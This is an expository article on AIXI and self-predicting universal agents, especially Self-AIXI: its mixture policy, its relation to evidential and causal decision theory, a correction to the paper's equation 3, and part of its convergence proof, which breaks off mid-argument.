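# Universal agents that predict their own actions

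## How AIXI treats its own actions, and what it would mean to predict them

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 by combining Solomonoff induction, a method for predicting any sequence that a computer program could generate, with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards how to act. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and researchers use it as a limiting case. Shane Legg and Hutter later proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward across all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that, by definition, no agent scores higher than AIXI on this measure.

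AIXI assigns probabilities to its possible observations but not to its own actions. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons from outside the game. Since 2023, researchers have defined several relatives of AIXI that predict their own actions. Some have separate beliefs about the world and their own policy, while others have a single set of beliefs about a world that includes them. How either kind differs from AIXI depends on where actions appear in AIXI's definition.

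### The interaction loop and the value of an action

At each time step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ from a finite set, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The alternating record of actions and percepts before step $t$ is the history, $h_{<t} = a_1e_1\ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$. A policy $\pi$ gives a probability $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$ for each next action after any history, and an environment $\nu$ gives a probability $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$ for each next percept after any history and action. Both may depend on the whole past, so the framework covers environments with hidden states, with opponents, or with rules that change over time. A policy and an environment together fix a probability for every history:

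$$\nu^\pi(h_{1:t}) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})\,\nu(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k)$$

The value of a policy is the discounted reward that it can expect from the present history onward:

$$V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\nu^\pi}\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}r_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\Big)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. The factor $1-\gamma$ in front keeps the value between 0 and 1.

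The action value, or Q-value, is the expected discounted reward from taking a particular action now and following the policy $\pi$ afterwards:

$$Q^\pi_\nu(h_{<t},a_t) = \sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)\big((1-\gamma)r_t + \gamma V^\pi_\nu(h_{1:t})\big)$$

Averaging the action values, weighted by the policy's probabilities, gives the policy's value, $V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) = \sum_{a}\pi(a \mid h_{<t})\,Q^\pi_\nu(h_{<t},a)$. (The recursion here follows *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025). *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) omits the factor $1-\gamma$ before the reward, although its normalised value requires it.) The same present action can have quite different values under different later policies, so an agent must assume something about what it will do next in order to rank its actions. AIXI assumes that it will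 act optimally, which gives the values $V^*$ and $Q^*$.

### AIXI's choice

The agent does not know which environment it is in. It starts with a class of candidate environments and gives each one a positive prior weight $w(\nu)$. The mixture environment $\xi$ is their weighted average:

$$\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\,\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

After each percept, the agent multiplies the weight of $\nu$ by $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)/\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$. An environment that assigned the percept twice the mixture's probability doubles in weight, and one that assigned it probability zero drops permanently to zero weight.

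AIXI is the agent that plans optimally in $\xi$ when the class is as wide as the theory allows. The class contains every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and so every computable one. The prior weight is $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\nu$. Ten extra bits of description cost an environment a factor of 1,024 in starting weight. AIXI then picks the action with the highest $Q^*_\xi(h_{<t},a)$. Written out to a horizon $m$, which then goes to infinity, the choice is

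$$\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{m}\gamma^{k-t}r_k\Big)\prod_{k=t}^{m}\xi(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k)$$

The sums average over what the environment may do, and the maxima determine what the agent will do, including its later choices. Every probability in the formula is conditioned on the agent's actions, and none represents how likely the agent is to take them.

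That bar is misleading, as Aslanides (2016) points out in *AIXIJS*. An ordinary conditional probability $P(e \mid a)$ is the ratio $P(a,e)/P(a)$, which requires a probability for $a$. AIXI has no joint distribution over actions and percepts, so it cannot form this ratio. Its environments are more like programs that read the agent's actions from an input tape and write percepts in reply, as Sunehag and Hutter (2011) describe them in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*. Wyeth and Hutter use a double bar to mark the difference, writing $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ for the probability that $\nu$ produces these percepts when given these actions. This is not a distribution over histories, because with two possible actions, the first-step values of $\nu(e\,\|\,a)$ add up to 1 for each action and therefore to 2 over all pairs of action and percept.

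In the same notation, the weight of an environment after $t$ steps is

$$w(\nu \mid h_{1:t}) = w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})}{\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})}$$

AIXI's past actions determine which predictions the percepts test, but the actions are never evidence in themselves. AIXI updates the weights of its hypotheses about the environment only when it receives a percept, however often it has taken a particular action.

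### Dominance and the merging of opinions

The main guarantee for such a learner concerns its predictions. One distribution $P$ dominates another, $Q$, if there is a constant $c > 0$ such that $P(h) \geq c\,Q(h)$ for every finite history $h$. The constant may not depend on $h$. A mixture dominates each of its members. If $\mu$ is the true environment and has prior weight $w(\mu)$, then for any policy $\pi$

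$$\xi^\pi(h) \geq w(\mu)\,\mu^\pi(h),$$

because the left side is a sum of non-negative terms and the right side is one of them. When the mixture thus gives positive weight to what actually generates the history, the learner has a grain of truth.

Dominance limits how wrong a learner can be. Suppose that the true sequence is deterministic and that the learner always guesses the symbol it considers most probable. Whenever it guesses wrong, it gave the true symbol a probability of at most one half, so the probability it assigns to the whole sequence so far falls by at least half. Dominance keeps that probability from ever falling below $c$, so the learner makes at most $\log_2(1/c)$ wrong guesses, even on an infinite sequence. If $c$ is a prior weight of 1/1,024, the limit is ten.

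For random sequences the corresponding result is the merging-of-opinions theorem, which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. It uses the total variation distance

$$D_\infty(P,Q \mid h) = \sup_A \big|P(A \mid h) - Q(A \mid h)\big|,$$

the largest disagreement between $P$ and $Q$, after history $h$, about any event $A$ in the future. Applied to the mixture, the theorem is this: if $\xi^\pi$ dominates $\mu^\pi$, then

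$$D_\infty(\xi^\pi,\mu^\pi \mid h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

with $\mu^\pi$-probability 1. In words, an agent whose beliefs contain a grain of truth ends up predicting the whole future almost as well as if it knew the true environment. The environment need not be stationary, and it may contain other agents that are themselves learning.

The events $A$ include ones that no finite record could settle. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives the example of the hypothesis that all ravens are black. If it is true, the learner's probability for it tends to 1, even though the learner has only seen finitely many ravens. The theorem holds under absolute continuity, a condition slightly weaker than dominance, which requires that any event with probability zero for the learner also has true probability zero. Giving every finite history positive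 probability is not enough. For example, a predictor certain that a coin lands heads with probability 1/3 rules out no finite run of tosses. But if the true probability is 2/3, the predictor will never learn this, because it gives probability zero to the long-run frequency that will appear. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a converse in 1994, that a learner that rules out no possible finite history and merges with the truth must satisfy absolute continuity. Later proofs about self-prediction cannot easily do without some condition of this kind.

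Accurate predictions give accurate value estimates, because two values never differ by more than the total variation distance between the distributions behind them. AIXI therefore learns the true value of the policy it follows. This holds with $\mu^\pi$-probability 1, so it covers only histories that the policy $\pi$ actually produces. On an off-policy history, one that the agent's own choices would never or almost never produce, its beliefs can stay wrong forever, which can greatly reduce the value it achieves. Aslanides reports a theorem by Laurent Orseau that in some computable environment, AIXI's value eventually stays exactly 1/2 below the best achievable, on a scale from 0 to 1. By then the agent has settled on a policy and no longer considers exploration worthwhile.

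When an agent predicts its own actions, the theorem applies a second time with the roles of policy and environment exchanged. The agent's self-model is the part of its beliefs that assigns probabilities to its own actions. If the self-model dominates the policy the agent follows, the agent's forecasts of its behaviour merge with its actual behaviour.

### Input, evidence or intervention

Once a model assigns probabilities to actions, "the probability of this percept if I take this action" can mean more than one thing. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, worked out the possible meanings for agents that act repeatedly. They dropped the assumption that the agent is separate from its environment for two reasons. Other agents may run the same source code as the agent and so make decisions that mirror its own, and a machine that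 maintains or repairs itself needs an accurate model of how it works.

Their one-step model has a hidden state $s$, which holds facts unknown to the agent and may influence both the action and the percept. The joint probability factors as

$$P(s,a,e) = P(s)\,P(a \mid s)\,P(e \mid s,a)$$

AIXI treats its actions as inputs, so it doesn't need a model that predicts them. Someone specifies a distribution $P_a(e)$ over percepts for each action $a$, and the agent maximises expected utility under it. Everitt and colleagues name this approach after the statistician Leonard Savage. The approach does not specify how to obtain $P_a$ when the hidden state affects both the agent's choice and the outcome.

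Conditioning on the action treats it as evidence, as evidential decision theory prescribes. The agent first updates its belief about the hidden state on the action under consideration, and then predicts the percept:

$$P(e \mid a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,P(e \mid s,a), \qquad P(s \mid a) = \frac{P(s)\,P(a \mid s)}{P(a)}$$

Intervening on the action sets it without treating it as evidence, as causal decision theory prescribes. The agent deletes the factor $P(a \mid s)$ from the joint distribution and leaves its belief about the hidden state alone:

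$$P(e \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_s P(s)\,P(e \mid s,a)$$

The two formulas differ only in the weight on $s$. A small case makes the difference concrete. Suppose that the hidden state is which of two universes the agent inhabits, a universe here being a single distribution over whole histories that covers both the agent's actions and the percepts. Each has weight 1/2. In the good universe the agent takes action $a$ with probability 0.9 and the percept is good whatever it does. In the bad universe the agent takes $a$ with probability 0.1 and the percept is bad whatever it does. Conditioning on $a$ gives

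$$P(\text{good} \mid a) = \frac{0.5\times 0.9}{0.5\times 0.9 + 0.5\times 0.1} = 0.9$$

while intervening gives $P(\text{good} \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = 0.5$. For the alternative action $b$, conditioning gives 0.1 and intervening again 0.5. If a good percept is worth 1 and a bad one 0, an agent that conditions would pay anything up to 0.8 for the chance to take $a$ instead of $b$. An agent that intervenes would pay nothing, since in neither universe does the action change the percept. An agent of AIXI's type, with one environment that always returns the good percept and another that always returns the bad one, also arrives at 0.5.

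Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, has the same arithmetic. A predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box if it foresees that the agent will take only that box, and leaves the box empty if it foresees that the agent will also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time and both forecasts are equally likely beforehand. An agent that conditions on its action expects \$900,000 from the closed box alone and \$101,000 from both, so it takes only the closed box. An agent that intervenes expects \$500,000 and \$501,000, so it takes both. Agents that condition usually earn more here. They do worse in a second puzzle, where a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and someone offers the agent a kitten to pet. Petting the kitten would be pleasant and would not cause infection, but it is evidence of infection, so the agent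 that conditions declines. Everitt and colleagues judge decision rules by the utility they obtain, and conclude that by this standard neither rule is the final answer.

When an agent acts over many steps, there is also the question of how much of its behaviour should count as evidence. In action-evidential decision theory, the agent conditions only on its next action. In policy-evidential decision theory, it conditions on its entire future policy, including what it would do in situations that may never arise. Everitt and colleagues separate the two with a longer version of the kitten problem, in which the agent may first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. The policy-evidential agent skips the doctor because it would not pet a kitten if it met one, and it takes this as a sign of health. The action-evidential agent does not yet have this evidence, so it goes to the doctor.

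The sequential causal theory of Everitt and colleagues treats past actions as evidence. It weights the hidden state by $\mu(s \mid h_{<t})$, where $\mu$ is the agent's model and the history $h_{<t}$ includes every action the agent has already taken, but not the one it is now considering. Meulemans and colleagues instead describe intervention during planning as updating beliefs about universes on percepts and not on actions. The two descriptions can give different probabilities. Suppose that in the example the first percept is the same in both universes, the good or bad percept arrives at the second step, and the agent takes $a$ at both steps, each time with the same probabilities as before. Conditioning on both actions gives the good percept a probability of about 0.99. Intervening on the second action while counting the first as evidence gives 0.9. Updating on percepts alone at both steps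 gives 0.5.

Intervening also depends on information that observations can't provide. The two universes of the one-step example can be merged into one, in which the agent takes $a$ half the time and the percept is good with probability 0.9 after $a$ and 0.1 after $b$. Every history keeps its probability, so conditioning gives the same answers as before. Intervening on $a$ now gives 0.9 instead of 0.5, because there is no longer a hidden state whose weight the intervention would leave unchanged. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the modeller must decide which uncertainty belongs to the hidden state and which to chance in the environment, and they know of no general principle for deciding.

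Conditioning on an action $a$ fails if $P(a) = 0$, because $P(e \mid a)$ is then undefined and the agent cannot evaluate $a$. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the model to give every action positive probability in every hidden state. The agent's actual policy in their framework is deterministic, so the model is wrong about the agent by design. This requirement begins to matter when an agent learns to predict itself well, because it will push the probabilities of the actions it rejects towards zero.

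### Learning in place of planning

Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, the first of AIXI's self-predicting relatives, because planning takes so much computation, a reason that has little to do with these puzzles. AIXI's formula requires a search through every sequence of future actions and percepts. With only two actions and two percepts, a plan of twenty steps has about a trillion branches. When the environment is random or unknown, the agent must search again after each new observation, and the work of the previous step is lost. An agent that learns can instead store the results of past computation and reuse them.

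Practical systems already mix the two. AlphaZero and MuZero, game-playing programs from DeepMind, search ahead for good moves and train a neural network to predict the moves that the search selects, so that later searches need less computation and find better moves. Catt and colleagues regard this as a form of self-prediction that engineers adopted because it worked, without much theory of when it leads to optimal behaviour. Their own agent goes further. It learns a mixture policy, a weighted average of the policies it may be running, and uses its forecasts where AIXI would maximise over future actions, so it optimises only its present action. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) likens this to human planning, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will ultimately follow.

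This change does not make the ideal agent computable. An exact action value still requires averaging over all possible futures, and Catt and colleagues list both AIXI and Self-AIXI as impractical. But the change gives an approximate agent an easier quantity to estimate. The agent can estimate the value of its existing behaviour, on which it collects data at every step, instead of the value of an optimal policy that it may never have followed.

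## Self-AIXI: a mixture over policies and a one-step choice

Self-AIXI predicts percepts with AIXI's mixture environment $\xi$ and predicts its own actions with a separate mixture policy. Catt and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented the agent at NeurIPS in 2023 and proved that, under certain assumptions, it comes to perform as well as AIXI.

### The mixture policy

The agent starts with a countable class $\mathcal{P}$ of policies that it may be running and gives each one a positive prior weight $\omega(\pi)$. The mixture policy $\zeta$ is their weighted average:

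$$\zeta(a_t \mid h_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi} \pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})\,\omega(\pi \mid h_{<t})$$

Each time the agent acts, it updates the weights on its own action:

$$\omega(\pi \mid h_{<t}a_t) = \omega(\pi \mid h_{<t})\,\frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})}{\zeta(a_t \mid h_{<t})}$$

This is the rule for updating environment weights, with actions in place of percepts. A new percept does not change the policy weights, just as a new action does not change the environment weights. Percepts still affect what the agent expects to do, because each policy's action probabilities depend on the whole history.

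Suppose the class contains only two policies with equal weight. One always takes action $a$, and the other tosses a fair coin between $a$ and $b$. The mixture policy assigns probability 0.75 to $a$. If the agent then takes $a$, the weight of "always $a$" rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and after ten such actions in a row it is 1,024/1,025. If the agent ever takes $b$, that weight drops to zero and stays there.

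The mixture policy is a policy, since it gives a probability for each next action after any history. All the learning takes place inside this one fixed rule. Like any mixture, it dominates each of its members, so if the agent's actual policy is deterministic and belongs to the class, the limit on wrong guesses applies to the agent's guesses about its own next action. Catt and colleagues assume that the class contains the agent's policy, but they do not construct such a class, which is hard to do because the agent's policy depends on the mixture.

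Catt and colleagues say less about the policy class than about the environment class. They think a designer could reasonably choose either the largest environment class for which the mixture is still quick to compute or one large enough to contain anything the agent could meet. A prior that favours simple hypotheses suits both choices. Even with a large policy class, the agent may not need to evaluate each policy separately. Context tree weighting, a prediction algorithm, averages over a very large number of models with short memories without listing them, and Catt and colleagues expect that similar methods could compute the mixture policy.

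### One maximum instead of many

Self-AIXI chooses

$$\pi_S(h_{<t}) = \arg\max_{a_t}\,Q^\zeta_\xi(h_{<t},a_t).$$

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* writes this action value out in full. To a horizon $m$, which then goes to infinity, and with geometric discounting, it is

$$Q^\zeta_\xi(h_{<t},a_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{e_t}\sum_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\sum_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{m}\gamma^{k-t}r_k\Big)\prod_{k=t}^{m}\xi(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k)\prod_{k=t+1}^{m}\zeta(a_k \mid h_{<k})$$

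Self-AIXI's formula has the same rewards, discounting and percept probabilities as AIXI's. Where AIXI maximizes over each later action $a_{t+1},\ldots,a_m$, Self-AIXI takes a sum weighted by $\zeta$, so the only maximum left is over $a_t$. The product over $\zeta$ starts at $t+1$ because the agent chooses its present action rather than predicting it.

The difference is easier to see one step at a time. The two values satisfy

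$$Q^*_\xi(h_{<t},a_t) = \sum_{e_t}\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)\Big((1-\gamma)r_t + \gamma\max_{a'}Q^*_\xi(h_{1:t},a')\Big)$$

$$Q^\zeta_\xi(h_{<t},a_t) = \sum_{e_t}\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)\Big((1-\gamma)r_t + \gamma\sum_{a'}\zeta(a' \mid h_{1:t})\,Q^\zeta_\xi(h_{1:t},a')\Big)$$

An average is never larger than the maximum, so Self-AIXI never values an action more highly than AIXI does. The two values are equal if the mixture policy gives all its probability to optimal actions after every history that could follow.

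The average is useful in practice because the agent can estimate it by sampling. The agent can draw an imaginary future, taking percepts from $\xi$ and actions from $\zeta$, add up the discounted rewards, and repeat. Since values lie between 0 and 1, the average of a thousand such futures has a standard error below 0.016, whether each future is ten steps long or a hundred. AIXI cannot estimate its own value this way because it needs the best action at every later point. To find that action, it must compare the values of all the actions available there, and those values depend on the best actions at still later points.

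The agent still needs a model of the world to generate these imaginary futures. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) classify Self-AIXI as model-based because it simulates its model of itself inside its model of the environment.

### Why the self-model learns to predict improvements

An agent that forecasts its later choices can undervalue an opportunity because it doesn't expect to use it well. Suppose an agent plays a series of rounds, knows the rules, and cares only about the reward in the current round. In each round it can take 0.5 and stop, or continue and choose between two doors. The left door gives a reward of 1 and the right gives nothing. AIXI values continuing at 1.

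Suppose that Self-AIXI's policy class contains two policies, which go on to the doors equally often. At the doors, one opens the left door with probability 0.9, and the other opens it with probability 0.1. If their weights are 0.375 and 0.625, the mixture policy gives the left door a probability of

$$0.375\times0.9 + 0.625\times0.1 = 0.4.$$

Self-AIXI therefore values continuing at 0.4 and takes the 0.5 instead. Its forecast is wrong, because if it reached the doors, it would compare a payment of 1 with a payment of 0 and open the left door every time.

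Suppose the environment sends the agent straight to the doors in one round. The agent opens the left one and updates its self-model on this action. The weight of the policy that favours the left door rises to $0.375\times0.9/0.4 \approx 0.84$, and the forecast for the left door rises from 0.4 to 0.775. In the next ordinary round the agent goes on to the doors, because 0.775 is more than 0.5. Its better choice at the doors has led to a better choice at the earlier stage, though it never planned the two together.

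Catt and colleagues describe this process in general terms. The action that Self-AIXI selects is always at least as good, by the agent's own estimate, as letting the mixture policy choose:

$$\max_a Q^\zeta_\xi(h_{<t},a) \;\geq\; \sum_a\zeta(a \mid h_{<t})\,Q^\zeta_\xi(h_{<t},a) = V^\zeta_\xi(h_{<t})$$

In reinforcement learning, choosing the action with the highest value under an existing policy is called a policy-improvement step. The improved action then enters the history, so the mixture policy, which is the agent's self-model, learns only from improved actions. Meulemans and colleagues note that the mixture policy can learn this pattern and predict further improvement steps. It can do this, rather than only memorise particular actions, as long as the class contains policies that themselves compare values and choose the action with the highest.

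Catt and colleagues argue that the class of all computable policies is rich enough for this, because the mixture is then a Solomonoff predictor that can represent the evaluation and improvement of a policy within itself. This is plausible if the evaluation and improvement are approximate. But no program can exactly compute action values in AIXI's mixture environment, so a computable policy can match Self-AIXI's choices only where approximate values are enough to rank the actions.

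Suppose the process reaches its end point, where the mixture policy $\zeta$ gives all its probability after every history to the action that Self-AIXI would take. Averaging over $\zeta$ then gives the same result as taking the maximum, so the recursion for $Q^\zeta_\xi$ becomes the one for $Q^*_\xi$. With a discount factor below 1, that recursion has only one solution, so Self-AIXI has the same values as AIXI and acts optimally.

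The words "after every history" matter because the agent may not learn what it would do in situations it never reaches. In the example, it learned what it would do at the doors only because the environment once sent it there. Otherwise it would have taken the 0.5 in every round, and its forecast would have stayed at 0.4. The proof that Self-AIXI approaches AIXI relies on an extra assumption about histories that the agent does not produce.

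The example also shows the effect of a policy class that is too small. As the agent keeps opening the left door, its forecast rises towards 0.9 but no higher, because neither policy opens that door every time. That is high enough for the agent to turn down the safe payment here. If the payment were 0.95, the agent would always take it, even after thousands of rounds in which the environment sent it to the doors and it chose correctly.

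### Temporal-difference learning and MuZero

Catt and colleagues compare Self-AIXI with temporal-difference learning, a standard family of reinforcement-learning methods. The simplest member, TD(0), stores an estimate $V(s)$ of the value of each state $s$. When the agent moves from $s$ to a new state $s'$ and receives reward $r$, it adjusts the estimate:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\big((1-\gamma)r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\big)$$

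The step size $\alpha$ controls how much each update changes the estimate. The method looks one step ahead and uses the stored estimate $V(s')$ for everything after that. Over many visits, a reward comes to affect the estimates of the states that lead to it.

Self-AIXI resembles agents of this kind in how it acts. Its only planning is to compare its current value estimates for the available actions and take the action with the highest estimate. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) treats Self-AIXI as a way to approximate AIXI's policy without exhaustive search. The paper also likens how Self-AIXI learns to temporal-difference learning, because Self-AIXI can refine its value estimates a little at a time by predicting its own actions.

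The door example only partly supports the comparison. The value of going on did rise after the agent made a good choice further along, but TD(0) would produce that rise by moving a stored number towards a target that contains the reward just received. Self-AIXI changes the weights of its policies and environments, then recalculates the value from the two mixtures instead of storing it. In the example, the agent already knew the reward behind each door, and the value rose only because the agent had learned something about its own behaviour.

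MuZero is closer to Self-AIXI in that it also learns to predict its own choices. Self-AIXI's mixture policy corresponds to MuZero's neural network, its maximum over present actions to MuZero's search, and its Bayesian update to training the network on the moves that the search selects. Catt and colleagues call this training distillation, because the network absorbs the results of the search. They regard Self-AIXI as the case that relies on distillation as much as possible, with a search only one action deep. MuZero searches many moves ahead, so it finds much larger improvements at each step but uses more computation.

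The following comparison comes from Catt and colleagues. DQN is an earlier DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games by estimating action values with a neural network.

| Agent | Learns or distils a policy | Plans | Models the environment | Bayes-optimal | Practical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Self-AIXI | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| MuZero | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
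| DQN | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

Two of the entries for Self-AIXI need qualification. An agent is Bayes-optimal if it maximises expected reward under its beliefs about the environment. AIXI is Bayes-optimal from the first step by definition, while Self-AIXI becomes so at best in the limit. Before its self-model is accurate, it may take a reward of 0.5 where AIXI would get 1. The "No" under planning means that the agent does not optimise its later actions, but it must still predict the consequences of each action it could take now.

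Catt and colleagues also see a safety advantage in the separate self-model. People can examine it on its own, which should make the agent easier to interpret and verify than one whose components are mixed together. They say this advantage disappears if a black-box predictor, such as a large neural network, replaces the Bayesian mixture. The self-model can also mislead an inspector, because the agent chooses by comparing action values and may not take the action that the mixture policy predicts. In the door example, an inspector who read the self-model would have predicted the right door, but the agent would have opened the left one. The self-model becomes a reliable guide to the agent's behaviour only after the agent has learned to predict itself, and then mainly in situations like those it has already met.

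### The weights in equation 3

The definition of Self-AIXI in the NeurIPS paper contains a mistake that changes which action the agent takes. Catt and colleagues express the action value as a weighted sum over all pairs of policy and environment. Their equation 3 is

$$Q^\zeta_\xi(h_{<t},a_t) = \sum_{\pi\in\mathcal{P}}\omega(\pi \mid h_{<t})\sum_{\nu}w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\,Q^\pi_\nu(h_{<t},a_t).$$

A footnote in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth*, by Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor, corrects the policy weights in Equation 3. The equation uses $\omega(\pi \mid h_{<t})$, the weight of each policy before the action under consideration, but it should use $\omega(\pi \mid h_{<t}a_t)$, which also takes that action into account.

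The reason lies in what the mixture policy does next. Once the agent has taken $a_t$, it updates the weights, and all its later forecasts use the new ones. For a given sequence of percepts, the probability that the mixture policy gives to a sequence of later actions is

$$\prod_{k=t+1}^{m}\zeta(a_k \mid h_{<k}) = \sum_{\pi\in\mathcal{P}}\omega(\pi \mid h_{<t}a_t)\prod_{k=t+1}^{m}\pi(a_k \mid h_{<k}).$$

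Substituting this into the written-out value gives equation 3 with the updated policy weights. The environment weights don't need this correction, because an action does not change them. Equation 3 relies on a lemma that treats both mixtures the same way, which is correct for environments but not for policies.

A two-move example shows how much this can matter. The agent chooses $a$ or $b$ twice and receives one reward at the end, with no discounting. Choosing $a$ twice gives a reward of 0.6, choosing $b$ twice gives 1, and choosing one of each gives 0. The agent knows these rules. Its self-model contains two policies, "always $a$" with weight 0.9 and "always $b$" with weight 0.1.

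Equation 3 keeps these weights fixed while it values the first move. If the agent starts with $a$, "always $a$" would continue with $a$ and earn 0.6, and "always $b$" would switch to $b$ and earn nothing. If it starts with $b$, "always $a$" would switch to $a$ and earn nothing, and "always $b$" would earn 1. The values are

$$Q(a) = 0.9\times0.6 + 0.1\times0 = 0.54, \qquad Q(b) = 0.9\times0 + 0.1\times1 = 0.1,$$

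so the agent starts with $a$. At the second move it can still get 0.6 by repeating $a$, and it does.

With updated weights, a first move of $a$ rules out "always $b$", and a first move of $b$ rules out "always $a$". Either way, the agent then expects to repeat itself:

$$Q(a) = 1\times0.6 = 0.6, \qquad Q(b) = 1\times1 = 1$$

The agent starts with $b$, repeats it and receives 1, as AIXI would.

Equation 3 also leaves the agent's beliefs inconsistent over time. When the agent considers $b$, it assumes a 90% chance that it will switch to $a$ afterwards. But after taking $b$, its update rule would make it certain that it will take $b$ again. The agent would therefore reject a good action because of a prediction it would drop as soon as it took that action.

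Other parts of the paper also depend on the updated weights. Catt and colleagues define the action value $Q^\pi_\nu(h_{<t},a_t)$ as the value of the policy after the history $h_{<t}$ followed by $a_t$, and for the mixture policy this includes the update on $a_t$. They also rely on the inequality that makes each choice an improvement, $\max_a Q^\zeta_\xi \geq V^\zeta_\xi$, which equation 3 can violate. In the example, letting the mixture policy make both moves is worth $0.9\times0.6 + 0.1\times1 = 0.64$. Under equation 3, the highest value of any first move is only 0.54, so choosing that move would appear to make the agent worse off. With the updated weights, the highest value is 1. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor conclude that equation 3 is probably not the intended definition, and their own definition of Self-AIXI uses the written-out value.

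They add that equation 3 would turn Self-AIXI into a kind of one-step causal decision theorist, whereas the corrected value makes it an evidential one. Under equation 3, the agent treats its present action as an intervention, so it learns nothing from that action about which policy it is running, though it still treats every later action as evidence. With the corrected weights, it conditions on the present action too. In both versions, actions are evidence only about the agent's policy. In Newcomb's problem, intending to take only the closed box would not make Self-AIXI more confident that the box contains the million dollars, because it updates the weights of its environments only when a percept arrives.

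The corrected value is consistent with the rest of the theory, but it does not always lead to the better action. Suppose the rewards change so that two moves of $a$ still give 0.6, $b$ followed by $a$ gives 1, two moves of $b$ give 0.5, and $a$ followed by $b$ gives nothing. AIXI starts with $b$ and switches to $a$. Equation 3 gives a first move of $a$ a value of 0.54 and a first move of $b$ a value of $0.9\times1 + 0.1\times0.5 = 0.95$, so an agent using it also starts with $b$. With updated weights, the agent expects to repeat its first move, so it values $a$ at 0.6 and $b$ at 0.5 and starts with $a$. It would do better if its policy class included a policy that switches from $b$ to $a$ and that policy had enough weight.

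The corrected value conditions on the present action, so it is undefined for any action to which the mixture policy gives zero probability. In the example, this would happen to $b$ if "always $a$" had all the weight. Equation 3 would still give $b$ a value of zero, because $b$ followed by $a$ pays nothing under the original payments. Including a policy that chooses at random in the class avoids the problem, because the mixture policy then gives every action a positive probability.

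## The proof that Self-AIXI approaches AIXI, and what it assumes

The central claim about Self-AIXI is that its value in the mixture environment approaches $V^*_\xi$, the value AIXI achieves by definition, as Self-AIXI gains experience. Catt and colleagues prove this under two assumptions. The policy class must contain the agent's own policy $\pi_S$, and the agent must be "sensible off-policy", which restricts what it may expect after actions it doesn't choose. They only conjecture that the second assumption holds. The argument below uses the corrected action value, in which the agent updates its self-model on the action it is considering.

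### Why the one-step gap vanishes

After any history $h$, four values stand in a fixed order:

$$V^\zeta_\xi(h) \;\leq\; \max_a Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a) \;\leq\; V^{\pi_S}_\xi(h) \;\leq\; V^*_\xi(h)$$

The proof compares four values, each no larger than the next. The first is the value of letting the mixture policy make every choice. The second is the value of taking the best action now and leaving the rest to the mixture policy. The third is the value of Self-AIXI's policy, which chooses the best action afresh at every step, and the fourth is the value of AIXI's policy. The first inequality holds because an average is never larger than the maximum, and the last holds because no policy has a higher value than AIXI's, which is optimal.

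The proof of Theorem 16 states the middle inequality as an identity, $V^{\pi_S}_\xi(h) \equiv \max_a Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a)$, but the two sides can differ, so the inequality needs an argument. In the door example, once the agent has opened the left door, it assigns probability 0.775 to opening it again. The one-step maximum is therefore 0.775, but the agent's true value is 1, because it will certainly open the left door again.

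The inequality follows from the standard policy-improvement argument. Suppose the agent chooses greedily now and the mixture policy takes over at the next step. Choosing greedily at the next step too can't lower the value, because the greedy choice is at least as good as the mixture policy's after every history. The same holds for a third greedy step, and so on. After $n$ greedy steps, the remaining future contributes at most $\gamma^n$ to the value, so the value converges to that of $\pi_S$. The rest of the proof still works with the inequality in place of the identity.

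Catt and colleagues can now bound the one-step gap, which is how much the agent gains by choosing its present action itself:

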